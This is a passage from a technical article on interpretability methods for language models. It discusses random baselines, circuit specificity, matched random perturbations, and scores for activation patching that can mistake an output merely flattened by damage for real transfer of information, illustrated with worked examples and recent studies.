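Some researchers compare their selected components with only one random set, which can be badly misleading. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. They showed it a grid of four pictures and forced a set of 100 attention heads to attend to one picture. Their score was the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the right picture minus its probability when they attended to a wrong one.

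Individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84. The 12 sets of heads that the researchers had selected for attending to relevant parts of images scored between −0.30 and +0.17, and none did reliably better than its random controls. A researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded either that the selected heads beat random ones or that they didn't, depending on the draw. More draws also allow stronger evidence, since a set that beats all of 20 random sets has a *p*-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, while one that beats all of 250 has a *p*-value of about 0.004.

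Two of the selected sets passed a different test, in which Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. Blocking either set lowered the correct answer's probability by about 0.12 more on images that showed the answer than on images that did not. These differences were 17 to 19 standard deviations above those for 250 random sets. Kadir and Sonntag also tested sets that they expected to cause general damage, including whole layers and random groups of up to 400 heads, and none produced a difference above 0.025.

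### Comparing with an unrelated task

Random components are often an easy baseline to beat because many components have very little effect on the output. Yavuz's 12 capital-city neurons beat this baseline even though they don't carry the answer, and any component that is necessary for every task would probably beat it too.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how common the problem is. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. Li and Subramani used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to find circuits in five language models for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. Each circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

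Zeroing a circuit usually lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. The researchers then calculated a specificity gap, which is the accuracy drop on a task from zeroing its own circuit minus the average drop on that task from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits.

| Units in the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
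| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Zeroing another task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks damaged a task nearly as much as zeroing its own circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Even zeroing only the components unique to one task's circuit tended to damage the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception. When its unique components were zeroed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

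Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP blocks. A neuron circuit may therefore be specific to a task but leave out most of what the model uses on any one example.

How specialised neurons look also depends on which unrelated task is used for comparison. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) zeroed the 1% of MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B that its method linked most strongly to coding. The average KL was 0.58 on coding problems and 0.02 on Wikipedia text. But the method had excluded neurons that also scored highly on that Wikipedia text, which partly accounts for the small effect there. On mathematics, which played no part in the selection, the KL was 0.22. This is still well below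 0.58, but it makes the neurons look less specialised than the Wikipedia result does.

In another test, removing five MLP neurons per layer, selected with a gradient-based method, cut accuracy on coding problems from 82% to 10%. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 94% to 2%, so the neurons were important for more than coding.

### Random perturbations of the same norm

When an intervention writes a new vector into the network, the control can be a random vector in the same place, usually with the same norm, or length, as the vector it replaces. Mehrafarin and colleagues took patches that had led Llama-3.1-8B to the correct answer and replaced each patched vector with a random one of the same norm. The model still reached the correct answer in 20.7% of cases. A random vector contains no information about the problem, so some of the original successes may not have depended on the information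 in the patch. Perhaps the disturbance weakened the instruction to answer immediately, and the model then worked out the problem itself.

Random vectors can have visible effects in other experiments too. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers of a language model, pushing the model's activity along them at strengths typical of its real features. At the three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of the directions noticeably changed the text. Most had no consistent effect, though, and none brought out the model's assistant persona as some of the real features did.

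Vectors with the same norm can have different effects on the output. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated a model's activations toward different directions while keeping their norm constant. The most sensitive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive, as measured by KL divergence.

Moving an activation in a random direction tends to change the output only weakly. A network's real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction is unlikely to line up with the directions that later layers use. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it towards a random one. A norm-matched random control is therefore too weak, since almost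 any vector taken from a real run will seem to have an unusually large effect by comparison.

One remedy is to build the control from real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes using the difference between two unrelated activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged this difference over 30 random pairs. A direction built this way reflects how real activations vary but has no consistent meaning.

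### Random perturbations of the same impact

A more direct remedy is to adjust the random perturbation until it changes the output as much as the real intervention does. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this control to study whether language models can detect alterations to their internal activity. A model might answer "yes" because it detects the particular alteration, or because any disturbance makes "yes" more likely. To separate these explanations, Ferrara chose a random direction at the same location and adjusted its strength until the average JS divergence from the normal output matched that of the real intervention.

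In Qwen2.5-7B, the random direction's impact closely matched the intervention's (0.231 against 0.234). In Mistral-7B, the random direction had about 40% more impact (0.080 against 0.057). The other six models had only a norm-matched control. None of the eight models could reliably distinguish the intervention from no intervention, and none reported it more reliably than the random perturbation.

Some models reported a change more often after the random perturbation than after the real intervention. For Phi-4, the rates were 58% and about 30%. Ferrara suggests that the reports respond to disturbance in general, but Phi-4's random perturbation matched the real intervention only in norm, so it may have disturbed the model more.

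Researchers can match impact for ablations as well. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares removing 130 heads with removing random sets of heads chosen to lower accuracy by a similar amount. Removing the random sets lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, but the drop ranged from 0 to 8.5 points, so individual sets were only loosely matched. Removing the 130 heads disturbed the model's representation of concepts less than removing the random sets did, which suggests that the resulting loss of accuracy did not come from damage to that representation.

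Two interventions with exactly the same JS divergence can still change the output in different directions. The transfer patch and the exchanged patch have identical JS divergences, so each would be a perfect impact-matched control for the other, and only the separate probabilities of Paris and Berlin distinguish them.

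## Measuring closeness to the donor's output

A score that uses the donor's output rises as the patched output approaches the donor's, so it can distinguish a shift to Paris from an equal shift to Berlin. But every such score also rises when a patch merely flattens the output, because a flat output is usually closer to the donor's than the recipient's confident answer was.

### The recovered fraction

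The most common score uses only two answers, the donor class and the recipient's own answer. The logit difference (LD) is the donor class's logit minus the recipient's, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities. In the Colosseum example it is log(0.10/0.80) = −2.08 in the recipient run and +2.08 in the donor run. The recovered fraction is how far the patch moves this difference from one value to the other:

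*R* = (LD patched − LD recipient) / (LD donor − LD recipient)

The transfer patch has a logit difference of log(0.56/0.34) = 0.50, so its recovered fraction is (0.50 + 2.08)/4.16 = 0.62. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully reproduces the donor's preference scores 1.

The score can leave this range if a patch pushes the network past the donor's preference or in the opposite direction. In some experiments, even a complete transfer would not score 1. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), for example, studies how a language model picks the largest of several numbers. The answer that a patch should produce in this task is not an answer to the donor prompt, so the donor run may not favour it. The recovered fraction still puts every patch on a common scale.

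### Why logit difference replaced probability

Meng and colleagues scored their causal tracing by the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda compared that choice with the recovered fraction and with a score based on KL divergence, which measures how much the patch reduces the KL from the donor's output:

KL(donor ‖ recipient) − KL(donor ‖ patched)

The choice between probability and logit difference as the score affected where the important activity seemed to be. When MLP layers in GPT-2 XL were patched with activity from a prompt about a different landmark, the last token of the landmark's name looked 4.33 times as important as the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times as important by logit difference. Meng and colleagues had singled out the last token, so their claim looks much stronger when probability is the score.

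Probability can also miss components that make an answer less likely. Earlier research on the smallest GPT-2 had identified two attention heads that lower the score of the right name in sentences about Mary and John. In Zhang and Nanda's recipient runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as harmful only if its effect was below about −0.027, so they missed one of the two heads, which had an effect of −0.022. Logit difference has no such floor, and with it they detected both heads. When they replaced all the names in the sentence, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and they missed both heads using probability.

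*How to use and interpret activation patching* gives a more general argument for logit difference. Each component adds its output to the network's running vector, so it tends to change a logit difference by a fixed amount. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The log-probability of a single answer is less erratic, but it levels off once that answer is by far the most likely. It also rises whether a component boosts Mary specifically or every name, whereas an equal boost to both names leaves the logit difference unchanged.

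*Beyond Patching* (2026) still reports the difference in probability between two answers alongside the logit difference, partly because the probability difference always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. It also extends easily to questions with many right answers. If a prompt calls for any year after 1732, the score is the total probability of the later years minus the total for the other years.

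### Scores for the whole output

Some researchers want a score that covers every possible answer. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha introduced directional KL for this purpose in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, a study of steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Their vectors made models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Both runs process the same text, with steering on in the donor run and off in the recipient run. Steering changes the probabilities of many tokens, so a comparison of two tokens might miss part of its effect. If *p* is the recipient's output, *d* the donor's and *q* the patched run's, their score is

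directional KL = KL(*p* ‖ *q*) − KL(*d* ‖ *q*)

This score rises as the patched output moves away from the recipient's or towards the donor's. Cheng and colleagues used it to check their main results, which relied on logit difference. They ranked the connections between components by each score and tested how well the top-ranked connections reproduced the effect of steering. The two rankings did about equally well, so the researchers kept logit difference.

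JS progress measures how much of the original Jensen-Shannon divergence from the donor the patch removes:

*F* = 1 − JS(*q*, *d*) / JS(*p*, *d*)

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, use this score to study how language models choose a number when any number in a range would do. For several pairs of prompts, they sum the divergences in the numerator and denominator separately before dividing, so pairs whose outputs differ most have the most influence. A negative score means that the patch moved the output away from the donor's.

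The transfer patch reduces the JS divergence from 0.310 to 0.045, so its JS progress is 0.85. With the JS distance, which is the square root of the divergence, progress would be 0.62. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* reports the divergence from the donor without dividing it by the starting value. A divergence such as 0.045 is hard to interpret without the unpatched value, which here is 0.310.

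A fourth score is the ratio of two KL divergences. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, swapped a model's activity on a word such as "bank" between a sentence about money and one about a river. They measured

swap effectiveness = KL(*q* ‖ *p*) / KL(*q* ‖ *d*)

The ratio is 0 if the patch changes nothing, 1 if the patched output is equally far from both original outputs, and infinite if it matches the donor's exactly. In GPT-2, for words with unrelated meanings, the median ratio was 0.11 to 0.14 in early layers and 820 to 1,033 in late ones.

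### What a flattening patch scores

The table gives these scores for the flattening, transfer and exchanged patches, and for a new weak transfer patch that moves only 0.20 of the probability from Rome to Paris. Each patch's probabilities for Rome, Paris and Berlin are in brackets. Every score except the KL ratio is 0 for the recipient's output and 1 for the donor's.

| Score | Flattening (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | Transfer (0.34, 0.56, 0.10) | Weak transfer (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | Exchanged (0.34, 0.10, 0.56) |
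|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered logit difference | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Recovered probability difference | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Reduction in KL from the donor | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Directional KL | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| JS progress | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| KL ratio | 0.96 | 3.11 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The flattening patch carries no information about the city, but its recovered logit difference of 0.49 makes it look as if half of that information had passed through the component.

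The flattening patch also beats the weak transfer patch on every score. The weak patch's effect is small but purely directional, because all the probability it moves goes to Paris. A researcher who ranked components by any of these scores would therefore place one that only damages the output above one that carries information about the city. The exchanged patch, which pushes the network towards Berlin, also beats the weak transfer patch on two of the scores.

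#### Losing Rome counts as much as gaining Paris

The formula for directional KL shows where the flattening patch's score comes from. Each of its two KL divergences splits into a part that the patch cannot change and a part that it can:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) log *p*(*i*) − Σ *p*(*i*) log *q*(*i*)

KL(*d* ‖ *q*) = Σ *d*(*i*) log *d*(*i*) − Σ *d*(*i*) log *q*(*i*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

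directional KL = constant + Σ (*d*(*i*) − *p*(*i*)) log *q*(*i*)

The constant depends only on the two unpatched runs. Each answer's log-probability in the patched run then counts in proportion to how much more probable that answer was in the donor run than in the recipient run. This weight is −0.70 for Rome, +0.70 for Paris and 0 for Berlin. The constant is also 0 here, because the two unpatched outputs contain the same three probabilities in a different order. What remains is

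directional KL = 0.70 × log(*q*(Paris) / *q*(Rome))

Here, directional KL equals the logit difference multiplied by 0.70, so the two scores have identical rows in the table. Although directional KL covers the whole output, it gives no weight to any answer that is equally likely in the donor and recipient runs. The probability that the flattening patch shifts to Berlin therefore does not directly affect the score.

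The weights for Rome and Paris are equal and opposite, so a fall in Rome's log-probability raises the score as much as an equal rise in Paris's. Lowering Rome's probability from 0.80 to 0.34 raises the rescaled score by 0.21. The exchanged patch raises the score by only this amount because it leaves Paris at 0.10. The flattening patch gives the same 0.21 increase for Rome and adds 0.29 by raising Paris to 0.33, for a total of 0.49 (the two parts are rounded).

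The derivation also explains why Cheng and colleagues got such similar rankings from the two scores. If most of the difference between the donor's and recipient's outputs is in their two top tokens, directional KL is close to a multiple of the logit difference. Flattening would then raise both scores, so their agreement is not evidence against it.

JS progress uses a different formula but has a similar weakness. JS divergence falls as two outputs overlap more, where overlap is the sum, over cities, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The recipient's output has an overlap of 0.30 with the donor's. The flattened output has a higher overlap, 0.53, because flattening inevitably moves some probability from Rome to Paris.

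Flattening an output so that it gives both answers equal probability makes its logit difference 0. Its recovered fraction then depends on where 0 lies between the recipient's value and the donor's, so it is not always about half. If the recipient run has a logit difference of −6 and the donor run +2, the flattened output scores 6/8, or 0.75. Flattening therefore looks more like transfer when the recipient was more confident than the donor.

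#### Scoring the two answers separately

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends checking the two answers separately, as Yavuz did, because indiscriminate damage can raise the logit difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for 160 pairs of prompts in which a model chooses between a short-term and a long-term option. It reports the recovered logit difference and a recovered fraction for each answer's log-probability.

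In the Colosseum example, the transfer patch recovers 0.41 of the donor run's fall in Rome's log-probability and 0.83 of its rise in Paris's. The exchanged patch scores 0.41 and 0, so the Paris score easily distinguishes it from the transfer patch. The flattening patch is harder to distinguish because it scores 0.41 and 0.57, and the 0.57 reflects a real increase in the probability of Paris.

Separate scores work better when damage spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a patch makes 50,000 tokens equally likely. Paris falls from 0.10 to 0.00002, so its own score is strongly negative. But Rome falls to the same value, so the logit difference is 0 and the recovered fraction is 0.50. Directional KL also gives 0.50 on the rescaled measure, because the patched output is about 10 nats from both the recipient's output and the donor's, and the two divergences cancel. JS progress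 does reflect the collapse, with a score of about −1.2.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, guard against such a collapse differently. In models that follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", they count a change of answer only if "dog" and "cat" together keep a probability of at least 0.30. With this condition, patching in random vectors of matching norm changed the answer in only about 2% of cases. The flattening patch would still pass this test, because Rome and Paris together keep a probability of 0.67. Detecting it requires comparing Paris with a distractor class such as Berlin.

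### Equal steps that score differently

JS progress and recovered logit difference can differ widely for the same patch, so a JS progress of 0.5 does not mean that the network's preference has moved halfway. Huang and Liu give an example with two answers, in which the log-odds of the donor's answer are −16 in the recipient run and +8 in the donor run. A patch that raises the log-odds to −4 covers 12 of the 24 units, so its recovered logit difference is 0.50, but its JS progress is only 0.065.

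This happens because JS divergence depends on probabilities. At log-odds of −16, the donor's answer has a probability of about one in nine million, and at −4 it has a probability of 1.8%. Raising the log-odds by another 4 units, to 0, brings the probability to 50% and JS progress to 0.69. The first 12 units therefore add 0.065 to the score, and the next 4 add more than 0.6. A component that changes the log-odds a lot can look unimportant if the recipient is very confident, while one with a smaller effect can look important if the recipient is close to evenly split.

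The KL ratio is most sensitive to small changes in the output at the other end of its scale, where the divergence from the donor, its denominator, is close to zero. If a patched run gives Rome 0.12, Paris 0.78 and Berlin 0.10, the ratio is about 645. Moving 0.01 more from Rome to Paris raises it to about 2,600. Scott and colleagues average the ratios on a logarithmic scale, which stops a few very large values from dominating, but ratios of 600 and 1,200 may still come from nearly identical outputs.

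They also report the share of the patched run's ten most probable tokens that are among the donor's top ten. In GPT-2 this was about 0.34 in the early layers for words with unrelated meanings. Some or all of this overlap may have existed before the patch rather than reflecting a shift towards the donor, because their selection rule allowed an overlap of up to 0.4 between the two unpatched runs. The very low KL ratios in the same layers also suggest that the output had hardly moved.

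### When donor and recipient barely differ

Every score that divides by the gap between the donor and the recipient becomes unstable when that gap is small. If the donor's logit difference is 0.12 and the recipient's is 0.10, a patched value of 0.20 gives a recovered fraction of 5, and a patched value of 0.04 gives −3. Both patches moved the logit difference by at most 0.10, which could be noise.

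*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) faced this problem in a control experiment that used scrambled versions of token sequences that make a model switch language. With the scrambled sequences, the donor and recipient runs were almost identical, so random fluctuations would have become enormous percentages. The study therefore plotted the control in logits, and the patched values stayed flat at every layer.

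Another solution is to leave out cases where the gap is too small. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs of sentences whose outputs differed by a KL of more than 1.0. Cheng and colleagues applied a similar filter at every token of a model's response, since steering changes some tokens much more than others. In one model, they had 153,896 token positions with no minimum KL, 31,100 with a minimum of 1, and 2,423 with a minimum of 5. The minimum of 1 gave marginally better results than no minimum, possibly because it removed noise, while the minimum of 5 gave marginally worse results.

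However, a result from the 2,423 positions kept by filtering applies only to points in a response where steering drastically changes the model's prediction, and the component may behave differently elsewhere. Pooling the pairs before dividing, as Huang and Liu do, keeps every case but gives those with small gaps little influence on the total.

### Counting changed answers

The simplest way to avoid fractions is to count how often the patched run gives the donor's answer. Like accuracy, such counts record only whether the output crosses a threshold. Several components may each move the network part of the way towards the donor's answer without any one of them changing the answer by itself. A count would score them all at zero, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component moved the output past the threshold.

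Huang and Liu found that shifting a model's preference by the same amount can change its answer in one direction but not in the other. In one experiment a model preferred the number 17 over 15 by 0.390 nats, and an edit to one neuron changed this to a preference for 15 by 0.030 nats. Copying part of the edited run's stored activity into the unedited run moved the preference about 68% of the way to the edited run's value, but the model still answered 17. The reverse patch also covered about 68% of the distance, and it changed the answer from 15 back to 17 because the edited run had started much closer to the point where the two answers are equally preferred.

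Damage alone can also change a count. If the flattening patch had left Paris at 0.34 and Rome at 0.33, instead of the other way round, it would have counted as a complete switch to the donor's answer.

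## Comparing the donor's class with other available classes

A patch that transfers the city from the Eiffel Tower prompt should raise Paris more than Berlin, while a patch that flattens the output should raise both equally. The logit difference between Paris, the donor class, and Berlin, a distractor class, therefore distinguishes the two kinds of patch. This score excludes Rome, the recipient's own answer, so a patch cannot increase the score just by weakening Rome.

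In the Colosseum example, Paris and Berlin both have a probability of 0.10 in the recipient run, so their logit difference is 0. In the donor run, the difference is log(0.80/0.10) = 2.08. The flattening patch leaves the difference at 0, and the transfer patch raises it to log(0.56/0.10) = 1.72, which is 0.83 of the way to the donor's value.

| Recovered logit difference | Flattening | Transfer | Weak transfer | Exchanged |
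|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris against Rome | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Paris against Berlin | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 | −0.83 |

The weak transfer patch now scores higher than the flattening patch, and the exchanged patch, which favours Berlin, has a negative score.

### Choosing the distractor

Flattening scores 0 here only because Paris and Berlin were equally likely before the patch. Suppose the recipient run had given Paris a probability of 0.05 and Berlin 0.15. Flattening would then raise the logit difference from −1.10 to 0, which is 0.35 of the way to the donor's 2.08. To avoid counting flattening as movement toward the donor, a researcher can choose a distractor that starts out about as likely as the donor class, or average the raw changes over pairs in which the two classes swap roles.

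With several distractors, the researcher must also decide whether to compare the donor class with their average or with the strongest of them. If patched runs output the donor class 30% of the time, one distractor 30% and another distractor never, the donor class is 15 points above the average distractor but level with the strongest. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the stricter comparison, subtracting the next-best answer's logit from the target's. This margin was higher for the real interventions than for matched random ones, by 7.4 on questions about books and 5.2 on questions about the USA.

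The stricter comparison can hide small effects. When a network answers at random, the most frequent distractor in a limited sample will usually appear more often than the donor class, so the expected score is below zero. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found a similar problem when comparing interventions rather than answers. The study tested whether Ouro-1.4B, a small language model, uses the sum *a* + *b* when it calculates *a* + *b* − *c*. Patching the part of the model's activity associated with *a* + *b* produced the donor's digit in 1.7% of pairs. Patching the part for *a* − *b*, which the problem does not need, produced it in 3.2%. Merin's preset rule subtracted the larger of two controls, which gave the verdict "not used". When only the random-patch control was subtracted, the effect was slightly above zero and the verdict changed to "unclear".

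A margin between two answers can also improve because the distractor's logit falls. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) patched activity into prompts where a definition competes with a word's familiar meaning. Activity from the wrong prompt lowered the familiar answer's logit by 5.3 to 13.7, but it also lowered the logit of the answer the definition called for by 7.6 to 16.9. The first drop alone would look like success. Scoring the two answers separately, as in the previous section, reveals the second.

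### A predicted answer that the donor's prompt does not contain

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Parsa Mazaheri used a task with built-in distractors for comparison. Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model with 64 layers, received a short passage and a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, and had to give the letter for the passage's language. In one prompt, the table assigned W to Finnish, K to Japanese, V to Swedish and Z to Turkish. The passage was in Japanese, so the right answer was K.

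Each donor prompt had a passage in another language and its own table of randomly assigned symbols. Suppose the donor passage is in Swedish and the donor's table assigns M to Swedish. Mazaheri patched only the last twelve tokens of the prompt, so the recipient's table stayed in place. If the patch carries the language, the model should look up Swedish in the recipient's table and answer V. If it carries the donor's finished answer, the model should favour M.

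The letter V does not appear in this donor prompt, so the model cannot produce it by copying the donor's answer. In the random tables, however, the predicted letter was sometimes the same as the donor's answer, as in 8 of the 60 pairs in one set.

Mazaheri recorded which of the recipient's four symbols had the highest score after each patch, and calculated

gain = rate of the predicted symbol − average rate per distractor

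In the example, V is the predicted symbol and W and Z are the distractors. K is excluded because it is the recipient's own answer. If a patch destroys the computation and the model chooses among the four symbols at random, V, W and Z each appear 25% of the time and the gain is 0.

Comparing the patched run with the unpatched run instead makes a purely destructive patch look directional. Before the patch, the model almost always answers K, so the rate of V is close to 0. After the patch, the rate is 25%, an apparent gain of 0.25, even though no information about Swedish has reached the output. With 150 pairs, a rate of 25% is about seven standard errors above zero, so the false gain would pass a significance test. One of Mazaheri's own runs produced six confident false positives this way. The false gain is 0.50 with two choices and 0.10 with ten.

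Partial destruction creates a smaller false gain. Suppose a patch transfers the language in 20% of runs, destroys the computation in 40% and has no effect in the rest. The destroyed runs add 10 percentage points to each of the four symbols, so V appears in 30% of runs and W and Z in 10% each. V's gain over the distractors W and Z is 20 points, which is the true rate of transfer, while its gain over the unpatched run is 30 points.

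### Layers that transfer and layers that destroy

Mazaheri patched the model's running vector at different layers, using 150 pairs and three assignments of donors to recipients. Without a patch, the model answered 92% of the prompts correctly. Accuracy in the table is the share of patched runs that still gave the recipient's correct answer.

| Layer patched | Gain over distractors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
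| 24–33 | About 0 | 91–93% |
| 36 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 81% |
| 39 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 55% |
| 42 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 53% |
| 45 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 45% |
| 48–57 | 0.14 to 0.32 | 17–21% |

Patches at layers 36 to 42 transferred the language. With one assignment of donors, the layer 36 patch had a gain of 0.113 and an accuracy of 80.7%, so the predicted symbol must have appeared in about 14% of runs and each distractor in about 3%. Each wrong symbol appeared roughly as often without a patch as each distractor did with one, so the layer 36 patch did almost no general damage.

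When the patch was made below layer 36, the donor's language did not survive to the output. When Mazaheri patched layer 33 and checked later layers, the donor's language had disappeared. The most likely explanation is that later layers attended to the original passage, which was still in the prompt, and computed its language again, but Mazaheri did not test this directly.

From layer 48 upwards, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model chose the distractors at a rate close to chance. The positive gain in these layers is hard to interpret because much of the computation had broken down. Mazaheri suggests that such late patches replace the model's nearly finished answer with the donor's. This accounts for part of the effect at layer 57, where removing the 8 pairs with a shared letter lowered the result from 0.367 to 0.288. At layer 48, removing them made almost no difference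 (0.483 to 0.481), so some transfer may have continued there despite the damage.

Patching more tokens produced the predicted symbol more often but also lowered accuracy. When the last four tokens were patched, the predicted symbol appeared in 12.5% of runs and distractors in 2.5%, with accuracy at 80%. When twelve were patched, the predicted symbol appeared in 33.8% of runs and accuracy was 55%.

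The formula assumes that destroyed answers are spread evenly across the symbols, but in Mazaheri's check runs individual symbols appeared between 6% and 46% of the time. Randomly assigning symbols largely removes the resulting bias, because a favoured symbol is the predicted answer in some pairs and a distractor in others. The remaining bias was +0.004 with one assignment of donors and −0.015 with another. Even if every pair had been as biased as the worst one, layers 39 to 45 would still have shown a positive gain, but layer 36 would not.

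#### Other models

Patching layer 37 of gemma-4-31B-it, which has 62 layers, gave a gain of 0.11 to 0.17, with accuracy still at 74% to 77%. At layer 40, the gain jumped to between 0.55 and 0.65, and accuracy fell to between 9% and 15%. Mazaheri attributes the jump to wholesale copying of the donor's late computation.

Low accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a patch that transferred the language every time would reduce accuracy to zero. Judging from the figures for layer 40, each distractor appeared in only 7% to 12% of runs, far below chance. Copying would also usually produce the donor's own letter rather than the predicted one. The patch at layer 40 could therefore have transferred the language much more completely.

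A third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered only 61% of the prompts correctly before any patch. Wherever the gain was clearly positive, accuracy had already fallen to 34% or less, so Mazaheri could not distinguish transfer from damage. The design requires a model that answers nearly all the prompts correctly before patching.

#### Similar readouts, different effects on the answer

Mazaheri also compared a patch's effect on the model's internal activity with its effect on the answer. The comparison used a Jacobian lens to measure the internal effect. The lens estimates which words an intermediate vector would lead the model to output if later layers processed it as they do on average. A patch that installs Swedish should move the word "Swedish" up the lens's ranking of the vocabulary.

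At layer 39, Mazaheri patched three components on the same 80 pairs: the whole running vector, the output of the attention block, and one head within that block. All three patches improved the rank of the donor's language by similar amounts, typically 43- to 68-fold. The shifts were within 12% of one another on a logarithmic scale.

The three patches' effects on the answer differed 7.4-fold. Patching the whole vector raised the predicted symbol's margin over the distractors by 2.56, while the other two patches raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. The whole vector switched the answer to the predicted symbol in 29 of the 80 pairs, the attention output in 1 and the head in none. A lens can therefore show that a patch installed the donor's information without showing how much the output depends on it. However, counting only switched answers would have missed the small but real effect of the attention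 output.

### Predictions that differ from both original answers

In other tasks, a patch can lead the model to an answer that neither the recipient run nor the donor run gives. In one example from *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the recipient prompt asks for the larger of 12 and 61, and the donor prompt asks for the larger of 99 and 61. After a patch at the first number, the model answers 12. This is consistent with the patched component carrying the position of the larger number, which comes first in the donor prompt, while the value at that position still comes from the recipient prompt. A score that compared only the recipient's answer, 61, with the donor's answer, 99, would miss this effect.

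Merin used the same principle to test whether Qwen2.5-7B carries an intermediate result forward when it solves a two-step problem without writing out the steps. The model must first find *b* and then calculate *k* + *b* or *k* − *b*. Suppose the recipient has *k* = 1 and *b* = 5, and the donor has *k* = 4 and *b* = 2. For *k* + *b*, both answers are 6, but if the patch transfers only *b*, the recipient's answer should change to 1 + 2 = 3.

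Merin replaced the model's activity at all five tokens between the equation for *b* and the token just before the answer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin patched one of the numbers used to calculate *b*. In other pairs, where *k* was the same in both prompts and the answers differed, the donor's answer appeared in about 8% of patched runs. This larger figure is less informative because a carried *b*, copies of the original numbers and a weakly formed final answer would all produce the same output.

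Thavarasa and Sukumar tested a rule with three outputs in Gemma-3-4B: "dog" for numbers of at least 5, "cat" for 2 to 4, and "cow" for 0 or 1. The recipient's number was at least 5, so its answer was "dog". For the donors, the researchers rotated which word the rule assigned to each group, so that the number's group and the answer word pointed to different outputs.

| Donor's number | Donor's own answer | Prediction if the patch carries the group | Prediction if it carries the word | Runs that changed to "cat" |
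|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | cat | cat | cat | 100% |
| At least 5, rotated rule | cat | dog | cat | 0% |
| 2 to 4, rotated rule | dog | cat | dog | 98% |

These results come from a band of middle layers, where the patches clearly carried the group. In the last row, both original answers were "dog", yet the patched model answered "cat". General damage cannot easily explain why a donor with the answer "cat" left the output unchanged while a donor with the answer "dog" changed it. From layer 23 onwards, the patched output followed the answer word instead.

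The two-answer version of the task showed the same pattern in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where one rate was 0.57, just below the preset threshold of 0.60. The researchers ran the three-answer version only in Gemma-3-4B and only in English.

### Discarding collapsed outputs

The logit difference between Paris and Berlin depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, not on how likely either one is. If a patch leaves Paris at 0.0056 and Berlin at 0.0010, the ratio is the same as after the transfer patch, so the recovered logit difference is again 0.83. But the two cities together now have less than 1% of the probability, and the model might output a line break or a fragment of another word.

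The label-mass gate from the previous section excludes such cases by requiring the available answers to have a combined probability of at least 0.30. With this gate, Thavarasa and Sukumar found that vectors from an unrelated prompt changed the answer only about 4% of the time.

The donor-match rate depends on whether researchers exclude runs with collapsed output. Suppose 90 of 100 patches collapse the output and 8 of the other 10 give the donor's answer, Paris. The rate is 80% if the collapsed runs are excluded and 8% if they count as failures. Thavarasa and Sukumar count them as failures, which prevents a mostly destructive patch from looking successful.

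A gate can also reject runs in which the model is working normally. On Mazaheri's prompts, the model's most likely token was often a line break, with the right symbol ranked just below it. Accuracy was 14.4% when the top token was taken from the whole vocabulary, but 95.5% on the same prompts when the most likely of the four symbols was chosen. If a line break takes most of the probability, even an unpatched run could fail a gate of 0.30. The researcher should therefore check that unpatched runs pass the gate before using it on patched ones.

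### When a network favours one answer out of habit

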